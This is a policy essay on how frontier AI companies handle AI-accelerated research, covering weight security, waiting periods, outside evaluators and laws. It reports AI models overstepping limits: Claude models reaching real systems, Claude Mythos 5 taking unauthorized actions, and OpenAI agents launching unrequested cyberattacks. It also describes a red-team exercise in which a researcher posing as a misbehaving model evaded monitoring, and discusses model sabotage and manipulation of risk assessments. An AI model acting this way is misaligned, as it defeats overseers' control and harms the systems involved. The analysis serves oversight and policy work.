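All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and the main risk in this may be ordinary error. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A test that fails to draw out a model's ability makes the model look weaker than it is, so the company may conclude that it has not crossed a threshold when it has. In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time.

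Outside reviewers can catch some of these errors, but the company sets the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October review by METR staff of another part of the August report. Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any of its text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The team behind METR's November report had seen far more information that was sensitive, but redactions removed much of the evidence from that report, so better access for reviewers did not mean that the public learned more.

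Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought the November report was "missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Mother Jones considers this arrangement far less rigorous than the independence required of bank examiners.

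Access of this kind does produce findings that could not come from reading documents. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Anthropic learned of a weakness in its monitors and how to reduce it. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had covered the notes and brainstorming behind it, so current models would find this very hard to do.

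Nobody outside a company can make it apply a threshold it now considers misplaced. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, the company will change the line or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, thezvi expects the company to act as if the model had crossed it.

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its entry-level threshold two weeks after saying it was difficult to rule out having reached it. In July, the company clarified that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing. But in November it declared the remaining threshold met, when it could have pointed to its current models and waited. thezvi would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because a commitment they abandon in such cases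 is worth little in others.

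## Does faster research justify stronger protection of model weights?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all connect faster AI research with better protection of model weights. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A model that speeds up AI research would help whoever stole it to build more powerful models quickly.
2. The company could not undo the theft.
3. Governments and other capable attackers therefore have a strong reason to try.
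4. Ordinary corporate security would not stop them, so the company needs stronger protection by the time it has such a model.

A thief who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to develop many dangerous abilities, whereas a model that helps people make biological weapons provides only one. Google DeepMind warns that a thief with enough compute might soon go far beyond the abilities that DeepMind's other thresholds cover. The developer may not notice the theft, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. The thief could then train away the model's safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off.

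AI research also differs from other dangerous uses in who would benefit most from stealing a model. The people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have limited resources, and Google DeepMind thinks they probably couldn't steal one from a well-defended company. A model that can do AI research would be most useful to groups that already have large computers and skilled staff, including some governments with excellent hackers.

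### RAND's five security levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organization. It ranks five levels of protection by the strongest attacker each should stop. The measures for SL3 and SL4 below are Google DeepMind's examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack | Typical measures |
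|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic company security, such as strong logins and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encryption, and weights only on approved systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | 10 people, several months, $1 million | No access to weights by one person acting alone, and controls on outgoing data |
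| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated weights, and stronger security at data centres |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, and extreme physical security |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 means defending against ten times as many attackers with ten times as much money. These attackers may also have a government's legal protection and spies. Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

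A security level is a goal more than a checklist. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the RAND report, which the security company's chief executive co-wrote. It counts 38 kinds of attack and describes RAND's recommended measures as preliminary. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals but not its specific measures, so two companies could both claim SL3 with quite different protections. Google DeepMind also applies the scale to models that might copy themselves out of the company, though it concedes that RAND did not design it for that.

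### What each framework asks for

| Policy | Dramatic acceleration | Automation of research |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | SL3 | SL4 |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (2025) | Protection against governments, at minimum | Protection against most non-state attackers, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | About SL4 as a recommendation to the industry | The same |
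| OpenAI, version 2 | A halt until OpenAI has defined sufficient security | The same |

Google DeepMind goes no higher than SL3 for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows. The weights alone would be less useful to a thief, which makes it harder to justify measures that slow down the company's research. For full automation, it accepts the slowdown because a thief might advance too quickly for anyone to build defences. It can still accept weaker security for its model if that security matches what other companies give similar models, or if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

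Anthropic had firmer requirements in 2025. Version 2.1 of its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security had to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's employees, but not a government that targeted the company. Anthropic expected this level of security to require 5–10% of its workforce. If it could not protect a model to this standard, it could use a temporary substitute, such as an isolated network for the weights. If that failed too, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until it met the standard.

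If AI research accelerated dramatically, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, which had to prevent governments, too, from stealing model weights. But the company had not publicly defined ASL-4. Its 2023 policy had promised a definition before it released a model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first such model without one. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old system. Without a public definition, outsiders could not have checked whether the company met its strictest security requirement.

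In the same month, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger from a model that could replace an entry-level researcher was sabotage by the model itself, which generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. The risk of theft was therefore never its main reason for protecting such a model.

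Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from what it recommends to the industry. It recommends that, at the research threshold, a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to SL4, depending on which attackers remain outside a credible international agreement. The argument would also have to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan includes security research and much closer monitoring of its AI development, but doesn't specify a security level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the plan as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap.

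thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. It does still promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if every competitor with an equally capable model has better protection. But it must first have strong evidence about those competitors, which it will rarely be able to get.

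OpenAI does not refer to RAND's levels. For a model at its High level of self-improvement, it requires layered defences, strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and independent audits. It requires the same controls for models at the High level in biology and cybersecurity. At the Critical level, it would halt development until it had specified sufficient safeguards and security. This is the strictest response in any of the three current frameworks, but its lagging indicator is a fivefold acceleration, so a doubling would not trigger it.

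Weight protection is common even in policies that don't mention AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found it in 11 of 12 companies' policies and capability thresholds in only nine.

### What a thief would gain

A thief needs computers to run the stolen model and test the model's ideas. How much the model would speed up the thief's research depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists have not settled. If compute is a strong bottleneck, even unlimited AI labour might at most double the research effort of a thief who was short of compute, though the thief would still have the stolen model.

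Most thieves lack the compute and skilled staff to do AI research with stolen weights. A criminal group could hardly run a frontier laboratory, but a major government could. Such governments are also the hardest thieves to stop, and SL3 is not meant to keep them out. If the concern is what a thief could achieve by doing AI research, that supports SL4 or higher, and SL3 looks like an awkward compromise. The best defence of SL3 is that it protects against criminals, who could sell the weights to a government or publish them. SL3 also removes the easy ways in, so a government would have to spend more and take greater risks.

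Google DeepMind is right that a company's speedup depends on more than weights. Internal software, records of past experiments, and staff who know when to trust the model may also contribute. But attackers who get far enough into a network to copy the weights may also be able to copy software and records, and a strong coding model could help them rebuild what they couldn't copy. They also have less to reproduce if the model needs little human direction, which supports Google DeepMind's decision to ask for more protection once a model can do a whole team's work.

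A company's rate of progress is a poor guide to how useful its weights would be to a thief. Suppose two companies double their pace, one by using AI and the other by hiring more people and buying more chips. Someone who stole the second company's model would not get the people or the chips. METR's judgment that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is therefore more relevant to weight security than the twofold acceleration itself. Anthropic's policy also does not count steady overall progress as acceleration, even if AI does most of the research, though the model would be just as useful to a thief as if progress had doubled. A direct test of what the model can do in research would be a better trigger for stronger weight protection.

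Acceleration, whatever its cause, shortens the time available to improve security. If a new security system takes 18 months to install and progress is twice as fast as before, models will improve as much during installation as they previously would have in three years. A stolen model would also become outdated sooner, but that helps little if the thief still has access to the network and can steal the next one.

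### Protecting research secrets

Better weight security would not stop a competitor from learning how a company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to training methods and design know-how. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee could reveal a valuable method in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen.

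Model weights are also much larger than a description of a new training method, which could fit in one message. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. If a company limited outgoing data from the servers that hold it to 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights would take 23 days, which would give monitoring software a good chance of detecting it.

The method might also be worth more than the weights. If it made training three times as efficient, a thief could get the same results with a third of the compute, and could use the method again for every later model. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that such secrets can be very valuable, though less so among the best models. But a thief without much compute would benefit more from a finished model than from instructions for training one.

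RAND counts 44 kinds of attack on research secrets and proposes five levels of protection, matched to five classes of attacker. It describes what each level involves but does not prescribe one. The three companies' research thresholds, by contrast, concentrate on access to models and their weights. In February, Anthropic considered a security project to identify its most valuable methods and find better ways to protect them, according to its *Previous goals*, but in April it chose two others. When the company later redacted METR's report, Sam McCandlish argued that details of the speedup could help others go faster. If he is right, those details should be protected from espionage as well as withheld from publication.

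Secrecy has drawbacks inside a company too. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could leak the information, but also the number who could find mistakes in it.

### The cost of security and the limits of acting alone

Strict security slows research because researchers who use a model every day have to go through more checks. Anthropic built a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, mainly to measure the lost productivity, but has not published a figure. Some loss may be acceptable if the original worry is that research is moving too fast. If a company's rate of progress has doubled and stronger security then cuts that rate by a fifth, the company is still progressing 1.6 times as fast as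 it was before the doubling.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind competitors with weaker protection. Anthropic gives this reason for not committing to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and Google DeepMind says its own recommendations would be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopted them. For example, suppose three companies have equally capable models, and thieves have a 20% chance of success against each company in a year. The chance that they steal at least one model is 49%. If one company prevents all theft, the overall chance falls only to 36%, and it falls less if the thieves concentrate on the other two. If all three companies reduce their individual risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to 14%.

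A company's security matters much more when the company is clearly ahead, because no one else has an equally valuable model to steal. Anthropic accepts this. If it has a model past its research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

Competition is also a weaker argument against security than against a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, with one executive objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Pausing gives competitors time to catch up, whereas protecting weights slows a company somewhat but also prevents competitors from catching up by theft. Even a company that cares only about its lead therefore has reason to invest in security,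 though perhaps not enough to reach SL4.

### Security at the companies in 2026

Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to its most powerful models and aims to protect their weights well against most theft attempts, but says it cannot guarantee how effective the protections will be against future attackers. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that the company also planned to search offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also lists weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model.

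The company's public roadmap gives a better idea of its progress:

| Security goal | Target date | Status on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of research under extreme security | May 15, later moved to September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| Prototype to verify which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Open |
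| Most of a long list of improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, with data-centre and platform security added |

Anthropic delayed the first prototype to work on the long list of improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that the prototype was useful. The second prototype checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, so that an attacker cannot secretly alter or replace the model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal model traffic and found one harmless fault.

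Events over the summer showed that simple errors can defeat a security barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. A configuration error in an outside company's test environment had let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately provided internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security as well as flaws in the models' behaviour. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but protecting weights depends on similar barriers, often at several companies at once. Anthropic's 2025 policy had already required it to document how models would stay secure in a partner's systems.

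Outsiders have verified little about how well the companies protect their weights. In February, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, but not its weight security. Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of its policy, but this covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI's framework calls for regular independent security audits and public summaries of the main findings. No public audit appears to have placed any of the three companies at a particular RAND level. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences from attackers, which is partly why Anthropic redacts its roadmap. But auditors could test the defences in private and publish only the class of attacker they expect the defences to stop.

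On November 10, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met, nearly eight months before the target date for its broadest security goal. It had expected to finish most of its roadmap by the time it reached the threshold, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027. Later in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next flagship model. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and would move more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any known or suspected incident, and that the company would extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied with its progress.

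InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities and was introducing isolated computer clusters to protect data. According to the same report, the main risk Amodei named was recursive self-improvement, which the threshold is meant to detect. Protection therefore rose around the time Anthropic met its threshold, though much of the work had begun earlier. It is not possible to tell from the number of repairs how many serious weaknesses remain or whether the company could keep out a determined government. The 2025 policy would have required that level of protection in response to dramatic acceleration, whereas the current policy lets Anthropic decide how much security to add and how soon.

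## Access restrictions and laws aimed at AI-driven research

Protecting a model's weights keeps outsiders from using it to speed up their own research, but doesn't restrict the developer's own use, which causes the acceleration. Other measures govern how soon a company's researchers may use a new model, who oversees them, and when the public gets access. Most are voluntary, and none of the main laws in force depends on a measured rate of progress.

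Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for such limits in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. Another was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. The second essay, on November 30, added principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing.

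### Limits on a company's own use of its models

Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have a similar one.

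A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If research is g times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a wait of w days delays the next model by w × (1 − 1/g) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
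|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5× | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The delay is longest when a new model speeds up research the most, and nobody has to measure the speedup. That fits Amodei's comparison of a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But 14 days is too short to matter much. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become critically capable. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 90 days, the longest standard wait that Amodei wants the law to require, would add at most 18 months, which is closer to the time he hopes to gain.

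Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic follows the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used a new model, and that it decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned, but this could also make them more capable.

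Anthropic has taken other steps that affect its own research. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mathur reports that before using a significant algorithmic advance in training, the company assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models. This goes further than a review before release because it lets the company reject an effective method that makes its models harder to oversee.

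Other controls are still plans or apply only above a threshold. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and is only considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of that development. OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to critical systems once a model reaches its High level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds. It has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon reached neither threshold, so the model would not have required such a review.

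Records and human approval are less useful if people rely on AI to interpret the evidence. A manager who approves an experiment after reading only a model's summary has not independently checked anything. Anthropic's policy warns that by the time AI reaches the research threshold, it might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of evidence at that threshold, but AI is also supposed to search the company's development records for misconduct.

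### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check many of these controls. In the September essay, Amodei proposed giving outside teams desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as internal risk teams. The outside teams could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

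Anthropic has begun this arrangement with METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that his company would do the same. The head of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay as a whole, and Google has separately agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, who would not necessarily work from Google's offices.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promises but finds that the evaluators are not getting the full access of an employee, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The details of what is speeding up research are among a company's most valuable secrets, so this limit could affect exactly the evidence an evaluator needs. Still, an evaluator wouldn't need to know how a new training method works to check whether researchers used a model during its first two weeks. Usage records would be enough, which makes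 a waiting period much easier to check than an estimate of acceleration.

### Delayed and selective release

Companies have also withheld models from the public for reasons other than their effect on AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because, Scientific American reports, it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Restricting release makes sense for that danger because most potential attackers are outside the company and the delay gives organizations time to fix the flaws. However, Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access on the day of the announcement.

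The same restriction would do little to limit the acceleration of research. Anthropic's research staff were already using Mythos Preview in March, when the median respondent to a company poll estimated a fourfold gain in output. Keeping the model from the public did not slow that work. It may even have widened Anthropic's technical lead, because competitors could not use the model for their own research. However, the restriction hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei wrote that holding the model back had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

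In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. The stated reason was again misuse. The company wants better classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, before it releases more. None of the three companies appears to have withheld a model from users because it speeds up AI research.

Governments also have an interest in early access. President Trump signed an executive order in June that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But a model may start helping to build its successor months before a pre-release review, so a review meant to address acceleration would have to take place before internal use.

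### Laws and agreements already in place

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of frontier models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

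The law doesn't limit how much research AI may do or how fast a company may progress. Its compute threshold is also becoming a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. Those models would probably not count as frontier models, but the company would still have duties under the law if its largest model qualified.

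SB 53 also may not make Anthropic's doubling threshold binding. Anthropic calls the policy that contains it voluntary and addresses legal requirements in separate documents. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore has one submission for the law and another "for real".

In Europe, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities a company should consider. The company must always assess four main risks, including losing control of a model, which could result from AI that creates or improves other AI. European guidelines count a model's life from the start of its large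 pretraining run, so these duties begin well before release.

METR's template suggests a brief evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, and also before a company gives new teams access or uses the model to run significant internal operations. Checks tied to doublings adjust automatically to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows 9× a year, it doubles about every 3.8 months. At 81× a year, it doubles about every 1.9 months, so the company would have to check twice as often. The company needs no baseline and does not have to decide whether AI caused the acceleration, but someone still has to estimate effective compute. The Code does not prescribe this interval, and a company could choose another.

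Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a weaker measure in September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

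The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the areas that companies must monitor, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. AI research is not listed, though the list is not exhaustive. The accord specifies no capability threshold or rate of progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or test method, so two companies could both comply while checking different things. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

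### Proposed laws

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency set rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026).

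Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement. In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This describes a capability rather than a rate, and it is hard to apply to current practice. At Anthropic, AI led about a quarter of research and development in August while people supervised, and lawyers could disagree about whether AI was already developing new AI instead of humans.

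The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also describe superintelligence inconsistently. The press release defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The broader definition could cover a system much sooner.

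In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats did well in the November elections, but Trump has said that the government will encourage rather than restrain superintelligence.

In the November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
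- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test models, and regulators can block their release, training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- A significantly more capable model may not contribute to research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, a period a qualified agency could extend.
- Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

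Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The fourth principle, which Amodei calls a speed limit, sets a minimum wait and does not require anyone to measure speed. The wait would take effect after a large enough gain in capability, so a company might avoid it by making many small updates, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this.

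An earlier Anthropic framework, published in June, called for risk reports at least every six months and would have let the authorities block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Tech Trenches describes another earlier proposal, a draft bill leaked in October that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that only sped up research would be unlikely to meet that test until the models it helped build were dangerous.

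The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Soon after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise that language, and in November Amodei argued that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they negligently cause, even if they comply with the new rules.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it depends on |
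|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law in California | Compute (10²⁶ operations) and revenue |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code for complying | Compute (10²⁵ operations), then an assessment of capabilities |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | No number |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Capability, with no number |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | Draft | Expected harm ($1 billion or 50 people) |
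| Amodei's waiting period | Proposal | A significant gain in capability, then 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's fifth principle | Proposal | Capability compared with safeguards |
| Amodei's international speed limit | Proposal | Rate of self-improvement, with no number |

Only the last of these is based on a rate. Amodei raised it in September as something democracies might negotiate with authoritarian governments.

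### Whether a law should use a measured rate

The rate of AI progress is useful to lawmakers because it reflects the combined effect of all a company's models and tools, which tests of a single model can miss. It would also show when fixed legal deadlines had become too slow. If the rate doubles, a report every six months covers as much change as a yearly report used to.

Verification is the main difficulty, especially between countries. Amodei compared the international limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. It adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably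 detect them.

In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to slow development that the companies could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control because it would need the agreement of several well-funded laboratories in different countries.

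Verification is easier within one country, where the law could require companies to admit evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with enough access can estimate a rate, but its estimate, a range of 1.3 to 3, would be hard to use in court. If a law set the threshold at 2, the case would depend mainly on who had the burden of proof, because the range would not let the government prove that a company had crossed the threshold or let the company prove that it had not.

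A legal penalty would also give companies a stronger reason to manipulate the measurement. For example, a company could appear to slow down by giving its models a smaller budget for the test. An evaluator could fix the budget in advance, but would then have to fix every other choice that affects the score.

Even an honest measurement would lag behind the research, and a court case or regulatory decision would take more time. These problems matter less if crossing the threshold only triggers an inspection or more frequent reports, since a mistaken inspection takes up some of a company's time, while a mistaken ban could make it lose a generation of models. A measured rate is therefore better suited to triggering closer scrutiny than to stopping development. A waiting period is easier to enforce as an automatic limit.

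Critics also worry about who would gain power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading laboratories, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep others out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were already unhappy in August, when the White House discussed frontier rules with the largest companies.

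Exempting companies far from the frontier would answer part of this objection, but a company would still face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. A rate-based law could make the problem worse. If it prohibited any company from doubling its own earlier pace, a leader that went from 15 to 29 index points a year would comply, while a weaker rival that went from 8 to 16 would break the law. Followers can often improve quickly by copying known methods, so the law could protect the leader even though the leader's models were more dangerous.

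Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate their pace raises a similar concern. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, so the plan would need an exemption from the American government. Without a binding arrangement, however, each company has a reason not to slow down first. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives the example of OpenAI, which paused a large training run and later released the model even though outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. An exemption limited to safety rules, with a regulator present, would be harder to abuse than general permission to agree on release dates.

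The effect on open research depends on how lawmakers write the trigger. Without a minimum scale, a rule against AI developing AI could apply to a student whose coding agent trains a small model for the NanoGPT speedrun. The broader definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary could be a particular problem for developers who publish their weights, because they cannot control how others modify those weights. A rate limit on individual frontier companies would not restrict universities. But if the law measured progress across the whole industry, a university that published a more efficient training method could push every company closer to the limit, giving companies a reason to discourage publication.
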